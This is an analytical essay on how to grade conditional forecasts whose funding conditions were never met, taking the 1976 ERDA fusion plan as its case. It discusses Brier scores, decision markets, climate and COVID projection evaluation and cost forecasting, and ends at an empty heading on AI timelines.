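Weak need and prospects therefore best explain the cuts after 1985, which came too late to affect the 1998 date. They are a weaker explanation for the late 1970s, when the government passed up the prototype while oil was expensive, although its own reviewers had already questioned whether tokamaks would make good power plants.

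### Dates as bids for money

After the 1973 oil shock, Conn recalls, the government asked fusion researchers, "What can you deliver, and on what timetable?" At a meeting that Conn places between Christmas and New Year of 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission told the laboratories that their next big machine had to demonstrate fusion's potential and cost no more than $100 million. Oak Ridge had studied a tokamak that might reach ignition, but it would have cost far more. Princeton proposed to fire fast particles into the plasma and get much of the fusion from their collisions with it, which made breakeven possible in a cheaper machine. Princeton's proposal became TFTR, which cost about three times the limit, partly because of inflation.

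By 2003 officials were setting the date for a DEMO and asking experts what meeting it would cost. The department asked an advisory panel how to get one running within about 35 years, a timescale the panel took from President George W. Bush. FESAC's *A Plan for the Development of Fusion Energy* (2003) gives a cost of about $24 billion. Because the 35 years were part of the question, they are weak evidence of when the panel thought a DEMO was likely.

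Several plans after 1976 tied a target to money:

| Plan | Target | Condition | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, 1979, faster case | DEMO in 1995 | $12.1 billion from 1981, over $1 billion in peak years | No |
| Energy Department, 1979, slower case | DEMO in 2000 | $11.9 billion from 1981, $700 million in the peak year | No, about $5 billion by 2000 |
| OTA, 1987, "Independent" | Decision on a DEMO early in the 21st century | $500 million to $1 billion a year | No |
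| OTA, 1987, "Collaborative" | Same decision, possibly later | $400 to $500 million a year, with other countries sharing costs | No, under $375 million a year through 1995 |
| OTA, 1987, "Limited" | No date | Less money, research continues | Yes |
| OTA, 1987, "Mothballed" | No date | Research stops | No |
| Baldwin and colleagues, 1990 | DEMO around 2020 | $600 million a year by the mid-1990s | No, $373 million in 1995 |
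| Advisory committee, 1990 | DEMO in 2025 | $620 million in 1996 | No, $244 million |
| FESAC, 2003 | DEMO by about 2037 | $569 million in 2008, then $800 to $900 million a year from 2011 to 2018 | Almost certainly not |

(The 1979 costs are in 1981 dollars, those of Baldwin and colleagues in 1990 dollars and FESAC's in 2002 dollars. The verdict on FESAC's condition rests on later budgets. Even the $671 million that the program received in 2020 was worth less than $500 million at 2002 prices.)

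The government followed only one funding path, OTA's Limited one. OTA expected that on this path the United States probably could not establish on its own whether fusion engineering would work. That forecast has held up, but it was the easiest in the table to get right.

The other rows show that the government was willing to endorse fusion goals without paying for them. For example, the department kept the 2025 target until 1995, although Conn puts the eventual cost of the 1990 committee's program at more than $700 million a year, about twice the existing budget. By 1990, forecasters had good reason to doubt that the money would come. Baldwin and colleagues noted that nobody had funded the 1976 plan, and then asked for an increase of about 80%. Their date of 2020 was more an estimate of what that funding could achieve than a prediction of when fusion would arrive. A reader who wanted a prediction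 also had to account for the low probability that Congress would provide the money.

The planners' dates depended on funding that never came, so missing them doesn't prove the dates were wrong. But the planners had little reason to be cautious, because an early date might win money, and without the money nobody could prove the date mistaken. Some planners also made the target easier. Baldwin and colleagues wrote that their DEMO, unlike ERDA's, would not produce power at a competitive price.

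The estimated cost of finishing the job also did not fall. In ERDA's fiscal-1978 dollars, the remaining cost was about $9.0 billion in the department's slower case of 1979, $9.4 billion for Baldwin and colleagues in 1990 and $9.5 billion for FESAC in 2003. Between the first and last estimates, the government spent roughly $4 billion in the same dollars. The plans differ in scope, since FESAC included laser fusion and both later plans relied on foreign partners to pay for much of ITER. Some of the $4 billion only kept laboratories open. Even so, the 1979 estimate was probably too low, because $4 billion of work did not reduce the estimated remaining cost.

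One part of the 2003 plan, the National Ignition Facility, did get its funding, which came from the weapons program. FESAC expected the laser to ignite fuel early in the 2010s. Construction finished in 2009, but the laser did not achieve ignition until December 2022, about a decade late.

### The roadmap of 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2025) gives a target of commercial fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s. The final version of the roadmap, released on June 9, 2026, aims to scale up the private fusion industry by the mid-2030s, according to Nuclear News' *DOE's latest fusion strategy aims for commercial energy by the 2030s* (2026). This is a softer target than power on the grid.

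The new dates are conditional too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* makes support for the milestones depend on future appropriations and partnerships with industry, and does not commit the department to any level of funding. Marshall (2026) reported in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* that the administration was meanwhile asking Congress for a smaller fusion budget in fiscal 2027. In September, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Jay Obernolte led the introduction of a new fusion bill, announced in the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren and Obernolte Lead Introduction of American Leadership in Fusion Act* (2026), but its introduction did not provide any money.

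ERDA had at least published the sum it needed for each year, so anyone could later check whether Congress had provided it. The department has promised no sum this time. If the mid-2030s pass without fusion power on the grid, its officials can blame the budget, and critics will have no promised figure to hold them to.

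## Why an unmet condition blocks ordinary scoring

Weather forecasters score their forecasts by comparing them with the weather. On the strict view, ERDA's 1998 date can't be scored this way. The planners said what could happen if Congress paid for the program, and Congress didn't, so the forecast was neither right nor wrong. The strict view is correct as far as the usual scoring formulas go, but it creates a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust the next plan.

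### The Brier score

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. If it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the weather.

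According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to get probabilities out of experts, scoring rules measure how good a forecast was and encourage the forecaster to be careful and honest beforehand. The Brier score, where lower is better, encourages honesty because exaggerating worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming to be certain raises the expected score to 0.20. In general, someone who believes *q* but says *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on what the forecaster says, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*.

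### A forecast with no outcome

ERDA gave no probabilities, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose the plan had said "with Logic III funding, there is an 80% chance of a DEMO by 1998". To score that forecast, *o* must be the outcome after Congress paid for Logic III. Congress paid only 29% of it, so we can't enter 0 for *o* and give the planners a bad score of 0.64 just because no DEMO was running in 1998.

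Entering 0 as the outcome would grade a different forecast, the chance of a DEMO by 1998 with or without full funding. Suppose the planners gave a fully funded program an 80% chance, thought Congress had a 10% chance of paying in full, and expected no DEMO otherwise. Their overall probability would be 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, which scores 0.0064. For a pessimist who gave even a fully funded program only a 10% chance, it would be 1%, which scores 0.0001. Both scores are close to a perfect 0, although the planners and the pessimist disagreed sharply about whether a fully funded program would succeed.

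A scorer therefore has to void the forecast, as a bookmaker cancels bets on a match that isn't played. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 99% all go unscored. Giving every void forecast a fixed score, such as 0.25, would not distinguish them either, and a different scoring formula would not help, because every formula needs an outcome.

Most of the plan's dates would have been void even if Congress had funded it generously. The government could follow only one of the five Logics through to a DEMO, so nobody could have tested the dates for the others. ERDA also budgeted for only one DEMO, so building it as a tokamak would have left the dates for the mirror and the theta pinch untested too.

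### Bold forecasts about unlikely conditions

The chance that a forecast will be void also weakens the incentive to be honest. If *c* is the probability that the condition is met, a forecaster who believes *q* but says *p* expects to lose *c*(*p* − *q*)² by exaggerating. Suppose a planner thinks a funded program has a 45% chance of success but claims 90%. The exaggeration adds 0.20 to the planner's expected penalty if funding is certain, but only 0.02 if funding has a 10% chance of coming.

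A forecaster who cares only about the score still does best by being honest, as long as the forecast doesn't affect whether the condition is met. But planners also want money for their programs, and after several fusion plans had gone unfunded, even a small chance of getting it could outweigh a penalty for a bad forecast that would probably never be applied.

### The forecasts that do get scored

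The obvious remedy is to score only the forecasts whose conditions come true. The economist Robin Hanson recommended this in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), a reply to another economist, John Cochrane, who had defended experts with one big idea. Cochrane said that these experts do badly at plain forecasts but well at conditional ones, such as how much the economy will grow if there is a large stimulus.

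Hanson thought the main difficulty was the number of forecasts needed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. If only one condition in five came true, a conditional version of that study would need 140,000 predictions to leave 28,000 to score. Fusion planners have produced only a handful of funded routes to a DEMO in fifty years, and the government has not followed any of them to the end.

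A larger sample would not remove the bias that comes from scoring only forecasts whose conditions were met. In the invented example used earlier, Congress watches the experiments before deciding whether to pay. Forcing the money through gave a 0.45 chance of a DEMO, but the success rate was 0.66 in the histories where Congress chose to pay, which are the only ones a scorer sees. In those histories, a forecaster who correctly gives the chance under forced funding as 0.45 expects a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.22 expected by one who says 0.66. Scoring only the fulfilled conditions therefore rewards the evidential answer (0.66), although a legislator deciding whether to spend the money needs the causal one (0.45).

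### When the forecast affects the decision

ERDA wrote its plan for people who were choosing what to fund. This makes the incentives worse, because a forecaster who can influence that choice can also influence which forecasts get scored. Researchers study the problem through decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each option and someone uses the forecasts to choose one. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that because the chooser observes only the chosen option's result, an ordinary scoring rule no longer makes honest forecasting the best strategy.

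Suppose an official can fund either a tokamak or a mirror, and will pick whichever has the higher forecast. An adviser, whom the official will grade by the Brier score, believes that the tokamak has a 60% chance of working by the deadline and the mirror 10%. The adviser can tell the truth or run down the tokamak:

| Adviser's report | Tokamak | Mirror | Official funds | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
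| Honest | 60% | 10% | Tokamak | 0.24 |
| Misleading | 5% | 10% | Mirror | 0.09 |

The adviser gets a better score by lying. The mirror will very probably fail, so it is easy to forecast, whereas the tokamak could go either way. The false 5% forecast for the tokamak is never scored, because the official doesn't fund the tokamak and so never learns how it would have done. The adviser ends up with an excellent forecasting record, even though the lie led the official to fund a machine with one-sixth of the tokamak's chance of working.

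Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analyzed officials who always choose the option with the best forecast. They found scoring rules that work for a single expert, but showed that no rule can guarantee honesty when several experts forecast in turn, even if each thinks only about the score for the current forecast. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information elicitation for decision making*, extended the analysis to other ways of choosing, including partly random ones.

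Randomness is what solves the problem. If every option has some chance of being chosen, an adviser can't be sure that a lie will go untested. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the official can still give the best-looking option most of the probability. Suppose the higher forecast wins 90% of the time and the lower one 10%. The official then divides the adviser's Brier score by the probability of the option that was chosen, so a score earned on the 10% option counts ten times over. An honest adviser expects

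0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33.

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two ordinary scores, as if the official had tried both machines. If the adviser lies and gives the tokamak a 5% chance, the official will probably choose the mirror, but the probabilities still cancel. The expected total rises to about 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63, so lying no longer helps the adviser.

This would be hard to do with a fusion program. The official sometimes has to fund the worse option, and advisers have to believe that the official will. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a study of loans to small borrowers, gives construction projects as an example of decisions that are difficult to randomize. Congress would have had to draw lots over a program costing roughly $15 billion. If full funding had a 1% chance of being drawn, the planners' score would have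 been multiplied by 100 when it was drawn, so their final grade would have depended mostly on luck.

The adviser in the example also has no stake in which machine wins, whereas ERDA's planners would have spent the money. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) observes that earlier work on decision markets had assumed disinterested experts, and develops scoring rules for experts with a stake in the decision. Someone whose laboratory will receive the money is tempted to exaggerate the prospects of the option that funds it. Exaggerating is riskier than running down a rival option, because winning the money makes the forecast more likely to be tested. But a forecast made in 1976 about 1998 would have been graded 22 years later, while the next appropriation was only months away, so it is doubtful that any scoring rule could have had much influence.

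Even an honest adviser can leave an official badly informed if the official asks the wrong question. The paper *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (November 2026) points out that decision makers may not ask about an important outcome and never learn of the mistake, because they don't see what their other options would have led to. ERDA gave Congress a date for each level of funding but no probability that the tokamak would be rated "poor" in 1979. A legislator might have found that probability more useful than the date.

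### How experts explain their misses

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock's book about those 28,000 predictions, experts often excused their failed forecasts by saying that the conditions behind them had not been met. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that to test "if policy X, then outcome Y", someone must first establish that the government enacted policy X exactly as the forecaster intended. Governments usually enact something close to it, which leaves forecasters "a lot of wiggle room".

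Tetlock found that experts accepted defenses like this more readily after a miss than after a hit. Some of that gap was probably special pleading, but part of it would appear even if everyone were honest. If funding matters, underfunded programs will miss their dates more often, so most people with a genuine complaint about funding will be people whose forecasts failed.

A forecast that comes true even though its condition wasn't met is a better test of honesty. Suppose a DEMO had started up in 1998 on 29% of the Logic III money. The planners had made no forecast for that level of funding, so to be consistent they would have had to call the forecast void and decline the credit, which few people would probably do.

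One remedy is to settle the terms before anyone knows the result. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate bets with their reputations at stake, and that scorecards reward people for honoring those bets.

Gardner and Tetlock also doubted that experts have a hidden skill at conditional forecasts. They knew of virtually no evidence that experts predict policy changes, the usual conditions in such forecasts, any better or worse than they predict the consequences. They also cited evidence that people become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events. For example, people can rate a dam collapse in California that drowns many people as more likely than a mass drowning in California from any cause, even though the second category includes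 the first.

ERDA's 1998 date depended on four successive machines finishing on time. If their delays were independent, an 80% chance that all four would be on time would require about a 95% chance for each. A planner could easily find each step plausible without noticing how much confidence the final date implied.

### When the excuse is legitimate

An unmet condition is a fair defense if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand, if other people can measure it, and if it was in fact not met. Without the first requirement, a forecaster can search through everything that went differently and choose whatever helps. Without the second, nobody can settle whether the third holds. The 1976 plan contains several conditions, and they do not all pass:

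| Condition | Stated in 1976? | Measurable? | Unmet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic III funding | Yes | Yes, with a sum for each year | Yes |
| Logic II funding | Yes | Yes, with a sum for each year | Yes, but roughly met until about 1980 |
| "Adequate progress" | Yes | Partly | Disputable |
| National need and intent | Yes | No | No way to tell |

The defense based on Logic III funding passes easily. ERDA published the Logic III budget before Congress had voted on funding for fiscal 1978 or any later year. The agency also listed funding among the things "finally decided by others", so the planners had not promised to deliver the money.

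ERDA did not say how large a shortfall would release the planners from the date. This makes no difference when Congress provides 29% of the planned money, but it would have mattered at 90%. It matters somewhat for Logic II, because the program had received 84% of the planned money by 1985. A critic could say this was close enough for the early part of the schedule to count, and a defender could reply that construction money had fallen much further behind. A tolerance written into the plan, such as 10% over any three years, would have settled the argument in advance.

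The "adequate progress" condition is a weaker excuse. ERDA defined its ratings for the 1979 review, but the fusion program's own managers would have judged the progress. Critics of the plan would also count a delay caused by bad physics as a miss. If planners can cite lack of money when Congress doesn't fund the plan and lack of progress when it does, almost no result could count against the 1998 date.

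Need and intent can't be measured. ERDA described intent as what the nation expected and by when, and what priority the program had. Someone can always say afterward that the country lacked the will to build a reactor, but nobody can look up the level of will the plan required.

When the funding defense succeeds, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. Critics can't count the missing DEMO as an error by ERDA, and supporters can't cite the 1998 date as a successful forecast. The defense covers only the work that Congress didn't fund. Congress did fund TFTR, though with some shortfalls, so the date for that machine can be scored, and it was missed by about 18 months.

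## Methods that recover a partial score

Climate scientists, epidemiologists and energy economists also make conditional forecasts whose conditions often aren't met, and they have found several ways to grade those forecasts anyway. Each method can test some part of the 1976 plan, though none can establish whether a fully funded Logic III would have produced a DEMO in 1998.

### Correcting for the actual input

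Climate modelers have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit. If they guess wrong, their projected temperatures can be wrong even when their physics is right. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tried to separate errors in assumed emissions from errors in physics in 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001.

They first compared the projected warming with the measured warming. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences. Their second measure was

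3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*,

where Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in forcing in watts per square meter, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A model with good physics and bad emissions assumptions should do poorly on the first measure and well on the second.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming, and 14 were consistent with observed warming per unit of forcing. The best known came from a 1988 model by the NASA scientist James Hansen, which featured in testimony to Congress. Hansen's middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). The projection agrees with the record once the forcing is taken into account.

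The correction can also lower a score. A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 on warming over time but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. Mitchell's model responded too strongly to carbon dioxide and left out the other gases, and the two errors canceled. The average score across all the projections was 0.69 on both measures, so the correction did not raise scores overall.

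ERDA published schedules and costs but no model for predicting dates under other budgets, so a grader who wants to apply the plan to the budgets Congress actually provided has to supply one. The simplest model assumes that a DEMO starts once total spending reaches a fixed sum, regardless of how it is spread over the years. The totals for Logics II, III and IV give this assumption some support, since they all lie between $14.8 billion and $16.2 billion.

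If the DEMO required Logic III's $15.5 billion, the $4.7 billion that Congress appropriated from fiscal 1978 to 2000 was 31% of the necessary sum, so the model predicts no DEMO by 2000. Even if annual spending since 2000 had matched the 2026 rate, the DEMO would not arrive until about 2049.

That means the missing DEMO doesn't count against ERDA's prediction, but it doesn't support it either, because someone who thought in 1976 that fusion would take $100 billion would also have predicted no DEMO by now. Hausfather and colleagues had a better test because temperatures rose throughout the period, so they could measure how much warming each unit of forcing caused. A DEMO either exists or doesn't, so nobody can measure what fraction of it the $4.7 billion paid for.

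The result changes if the model includes spending by other countries. With foreign work at the $360 million a year estimated earlier, the world would have spent about $13.1 billion by 2000 and passed $15.5 billion in about 2005. By this measure, what the forecast predicted is already about twenty years late.

Some foreign work duplicated American work, so a dollar spent in Europe or Japan did not always bring a DEMO a full dollar closer. The predicted date depends heavily on how much of it counts (sums in billions of fiscal-1978 dollars):

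| Spending that counts | Counted by 2000 | Needed | Predicted DEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| US only | 4.7 | 15.5 | 2049 at the earliest |
| US, after yearly upkeep | 2.0 | 12.8 | After 2100 |
| US and half of foreign | 8.9 | 15.5 | 2017 to 2023 |
| US and all foreign | 13.1 | 15.5 | About 2005 |

Under the model, a DEMO should exist by now if at least 28% to 46% of foreign spending counts. The 28% figure assumes that Congress has paid the 2026 amount every year since 2000, and the 46% figure assumes that it has kept paying the 2000 amount. ERDA's description is a reason to count a good deal of the foreign spending. ERDA wrote that coordination with other countries made their machines "complementary rather than redundant", and it presented its $15 billion as enough for the United States to succeed alone. According to Rowberg, the programs in Europe and Japan were considerably larger than the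 American one by 2000.

The "upkeep" row deals with a different weakness of the model. Part of every budget only keeps laboratories open, and ERDA's totals suggest how much. Logic II lasts twelve years longer than Logic IV and costs $1.47 billion more, or $123 million for each extra year. Logic III falls within 1% of the same line, so the three schedules behave as if ERDA had used the formula

total cost = $12.8 billion + $123 million × number of years.

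If only spending above $123 million a year brings a DEMO closer, the United States had made $2.0 billion of progress by 2000. It made none from fiscal 1996 to 2000, because every appropriation was below that threshold. This calculation puts a number on "fusion never", but the number is too crude to take literally, because physicists learned a good deal on small budgets and a smaller program needs less upkeep.

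All four versions rely on ERDA's cost estimate, although the cost of ITER suggests it was too low. They also leave out the years it takes to build each machine, and they treat funding as independent of the research, but Congress set it partly in response to how the research was going.

The method Hausfather and colleagues used has a related limit. It assumes that temperature responds roughly in proportion to forcing, which works when forcing changes slowly. Hansen's lowest scenario, which held forcing roughly constant after 2000, failed the corrected test, even though the middle scenario from the same model passed. Similarly, ERDA estimated costs for budgets that grew for years, but the real budget fell by about 70% between 1978 and 1998, so a rule fitted to the plan may not apply to what happened.

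### Grading the nearest scenario

In December 2020, American researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to project the course of the pandemic months ahead. In most rounds, several teams modeled four scenarios, made by combining two values of one unknown (such as vaccine uptake) with two values of another (such as how easily a new variant spreads). Only one or two of the four could resemble what happened, so most of the projections assumed conditions that did not occur.

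Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) graded 14 rounds of these projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They first checked the scenarios' assumptions. In 14 of the 19 cases they could check, the true value fell between the two assumed values. Next, they discarded every week after an unanticipated variant had become dominant, which took 22 weeks on average in the rounds where it happened. They then scored only the scenarios closest to reality in the remaining weeks, which made up 31% of the original material.

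The Hub's combined projections did fairly well. Their 95% ranges contained the actual case count 79% of the time, short of the intended 95% but above the 40% for a typical single team. They also beat a naive forecast that cases would stay at their current level. But they predicted only 24% of the increases, which are what hospitals most need to know about.

Howerton and colleagues also tested their method. If the models were good and the graders had picked the right scenarios, the selected material should have scored best. It did in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so the models were sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

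For the fusion plan, the nearest scenario from fiscal 1978 to 1985 is Logic II, since Congress provided 84% of the money it called for. But construction spending fell from 96% of the Logic II amount through 1982 to 29% from 1983 to 1985. A grader following the Hub's rule would therefore stop grading new machines at the end of 1982, when construction funding stopped matching the scenario.

ERDA's yearly construction budgets show what Logic II was supposed to produce in that time:

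| Project | Logic II plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TFTR | Running in mid-1981 | Started December 1982 |
| Intense neutron source | Last construction money in 1978 | Never completed |
| Large mirror experiment | Construction money from 1979 to 1982 | Larger machine, finished in 1986 |
| Prototype or ignition test reactor | Construction money from 1984 | Not begun by 1985 |

The missing prototype doesn't count against ERDA, because construction funding had already dropped. The mirror is hard to grade because Livermore built a bigger machine than planned. That leaves one machine 18 months late and one that Los Alamos never completed, during years when total construction spending was close to plan. This is a poor result, but the sample is very small, and the program's managers had some say in which projects got the money.

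This method can't score the DEMO date because Logic II ran to 2005, and by 1986 Congress was providing less than half the funding the plan required. Logics II to V together cover 78 years of planned spending, of which only five to eight resemble actual spending.

Choosing the scenario afterward can also bias the comparison. Howerton and colleagues warn that it can favor the projections. A defender of ERDA could end the comparison in 1980, when total funding fell below Logic II, and excuse almost everything in the table. A critic could extend it to 1985 and count the prototype as a miss.

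### Scoring the steps that got their money

A forecast about 1998 can contain many smaller forecasts about earlier years. ERDA's plan had dozens, including the expected years for successive tests of its 21 program elements. A grader can score any of these forecasts if the work it covers was funded, regardless of later budgets.

TFTR is the clearest case. Princeton built it for about the expected cost after inflation, but it started 18 months late and never reached breakeven. Under Logic III, ERDA also expected about six alternative designs to complete "proof-of-principle" experiments by 1980 to 1982, but by 1979 only the Elmo Bumpy Torus was ready for such a test. Congress was still providing about three-quarters of the Logic III budget, so lack of money explains only part of the miss.

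ERDA's forecast could be compared with a simple baseline, like the naive rule in the Hub's evaluation. In 1973, 1976 and 1979, officials thought breakeven was about five years away. A 1976 prediction that it would still be about five years away in 1981 would have been more accurate than the experts' forecast.

An early miss should also lower confidence in the final date. Return to the invented example in which fusion is equally likely to be tractable or hard, and a funded program has a 0.45 chance of a DEMO by 1998. Suppose a funded TFTR would reach breakeven on schedule with probability 0.7 if fusion is tractable and 0.2 if it is hard. After a miss, the chance that fusion is tractable falls to

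0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40) = 27%,

and the chance that full funding would still bring a DEMO by 1998 falls to

0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.29.

The size of the fall depends on how closely the early step resembles the later ones. TFTR tested plasma physics, while most of ERDA's list was engineering. TFTR's breakeven date is also an unclear test, because Princeton did not use tritium until 1993.

Governments also tend to fund machines that are already under way or look most likely to work, so judging a plan by its funded steps should make it look better than it was. ERDA's funded steps still went badly enough to count as evidence against the 1998 date.

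### Predicting what other forecasters will predict

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose grading forecasters against each other on questions that will never have an observable answer. An organizer splits people with good forecasting records into two groups that cannot communicate, and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

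Forecasters could instead settle on an answer that takes little research, since they would all be paid for agreeing on it. The proposal relies on each forecaster believing that at least some of the others are doing serious research.

Karger and colleagues first tested the idea in June 2021, when they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, that would be known by the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the actual outcomes, and a second based on how close theirs were to the forecasts of a panel of top forecasters. A third group knew that nobody would score them. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third's. On a measure that included the whole range of each forecast, the first group did slightly better than the second.

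In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American COVID-19 deaths. They worked in the summer of 2020, when nobody could know the answers. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

But they could agree and still be wrong. The forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but there had already been about 317,000 before October. Those forecasts could be checked because they assumed no new policy, but the estimated effects of the policies could not be checked and might have been just as far off.

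Karger and colleagues worded their conditions so that forecasters would estimate each policy's effect rather than treat the policy as evidence of how bad things were. Governments impose mask mandates when deaths are high, so the forecasters had to assume that each policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. The equivalent question for Congress in 1976 would have been how likely a DEMO was by 1998 if Logic III funding started immediately and continued whatever the experiments showed.

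Two panels could estimate today how likely the plan was to succeed with full funding, and a grader could use their estimate in place of the missing outcome. Suppose they put the chance at 10%. A planner who had said 80% would then have an expected Brier score of 0.58, and a pessimist who had said 10% would have a score of 0.09.

The scores would be only as good as the panels' judgment. Today's panelists know how long ITER has taken, and that might influence their judgments about the 1980s. In 1976, nobody yet knew that strong heating makes a plasma lose heat faster, so two panels of fusion physicists could have agreed closely and made the same mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for other long-range questions, but say the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

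Another approach is to ask counterfactual questions about a simulated world. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, did this in a program called FOCUS. A researcher can change one decision in the simulation, rerun it and score the forecast against what happens.

Someone could build a simulated world for fusion, with hidden physics, machines that are sometimes finished late and a legislature that sets the budget. Forecasters would see the underfunded history and estimate what would have happened with full funding, then compare their estimates with a fully funded run of the simulation. This could show who estimates the effects of underfunding well, and whether planners tend to be too optimistic about what full funding would achieve. It couldn't settle whether full funding would have met the plan's 1998 date, because the simulation's builder would have to decide how hard fusion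 is.

### Checking cost estimates against real costs

Energy economists often ask experts what a technology will cost in the future and how far research budgets would lower that cost. *The Future Prospects of Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Díaz Anadón and colleagues, reviews these surveys and compares them with methods that extrapolate from past costs.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against the costs observed in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from experts and others from two types of simple formula. Moore's law assumes that costs fall at a steady rate over time. Wright's law assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. At 20% per doubling, for example, a $100 product costs $80 after one doubling and $64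 after two.

The formulas' medians were closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies, and their 5% to 95% ranges were much more likely to contain it, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*. Nearly all the forecasts were too pessimistic, whatever the method. The study's forecasts reached no more than ten years ahead. One of its authors warned that it covered a single period and technologies whose costs are correlated, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

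A check like this tests how well the experts predicted cost, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they understood the effect of research funding. Governments follow at most one of the budgets in a survey, so the predictions for the other budgets can't be tested, just like the dates for Logics III to V.

ERDA's cost estimates are easier to score than its dates. The date depended on two decades of funding, but the estimate for a single machine can be checked if someone built that machine or something like it. The estimate for TFTR was good. ERDA budgeted $100 million for the large mirror experiment, and Livermore's bigger version cost $372 million, or very roughly $250 million in the plan's dollars. The nearest comparison for the experimental power reactor is ITER, whose cost was at least twice ERDA's figure even before construction. The estimates got worse as the machines got further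 from anything engineers had built, which suggests that the $1.2 billion estimate for the DEMO was also too low.

The formulas that outperformed the experts would not have helped much in 1976, because Wright's law requires a record of units produced and nobody has produced a fusion plant. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a possible alternative from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much its design must be adapted to each site, then used the ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. When they tested the method on wind power and two kinds of solar power, their projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

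A tokamak would rate as very complex and heavily customized, so the method would predict that its cost would fall slowly. That seems a better guide to fusion than the general finding that experts are too pessimistic about energy costs, since ERDA's planners were too optimistic.

### How to write a forecast that can be scored

These methods work best when the forecaster has prepared for them. The difficulties in applying them to ERDA's plan suggest some rules for anyone who forecasts what an investment will achieve:

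- **Name a condition that anyone can look up.** ERDA gave a sum for every year in constant dollars, which was excellent. It did not say whether foreign spending counted toward the total, and the cumulative-spending model gives opposite verdicts depending on the answer.
- **Cover several funding levels, including disappointing ones.** ERDA's lowest schedule with a date was Logic II, and Congress soon fell below it. The plan should also say how to read between the levels, because the real budget will rarely match any of them.
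- **Ask what the money would cause.** The forecast should assume that the funding arrives whatever the experiments show, with no extra condition like ERDA's "adequate progress".
- **Give probabilities.** A date with no probability attached can be missed by twenty years without anyone knowing how surprised to be.
- **Set checkpoints within the first few years.** They should depend on money that is already committed, and they should test the assumptions most likely to sink the later steps.
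- **Publish the model.** Someone can then put in the real budget and see what the forecaster would have predicted, without having to invent a formula decades later.

A small table would have been enough. Here is one that ERDA might have published in 1976, with invented probabilities:

| Spending, fiscal 1978–85 ($ billion) | Breakeven by 1985 | DEMO by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 2% |
| 2.9 (Logic II) | 70% | 40% |
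| 4.8 (Logic III) | 85% | 75% |

Suppose the planners had also said to interpolate linearly between the rows. The $2.45 billion Congress spent in those years would then give a 57% chance of breakeven by 1985. No tokamak reached it, so the planners' Brier score would be 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A skeptic who had said 20% at that level of spending would have scored 0.04. One result is weak evidence, but Congress would have had it in 1985, twenty years before the DEMO was due.

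## AI timelines conditioned on computing power

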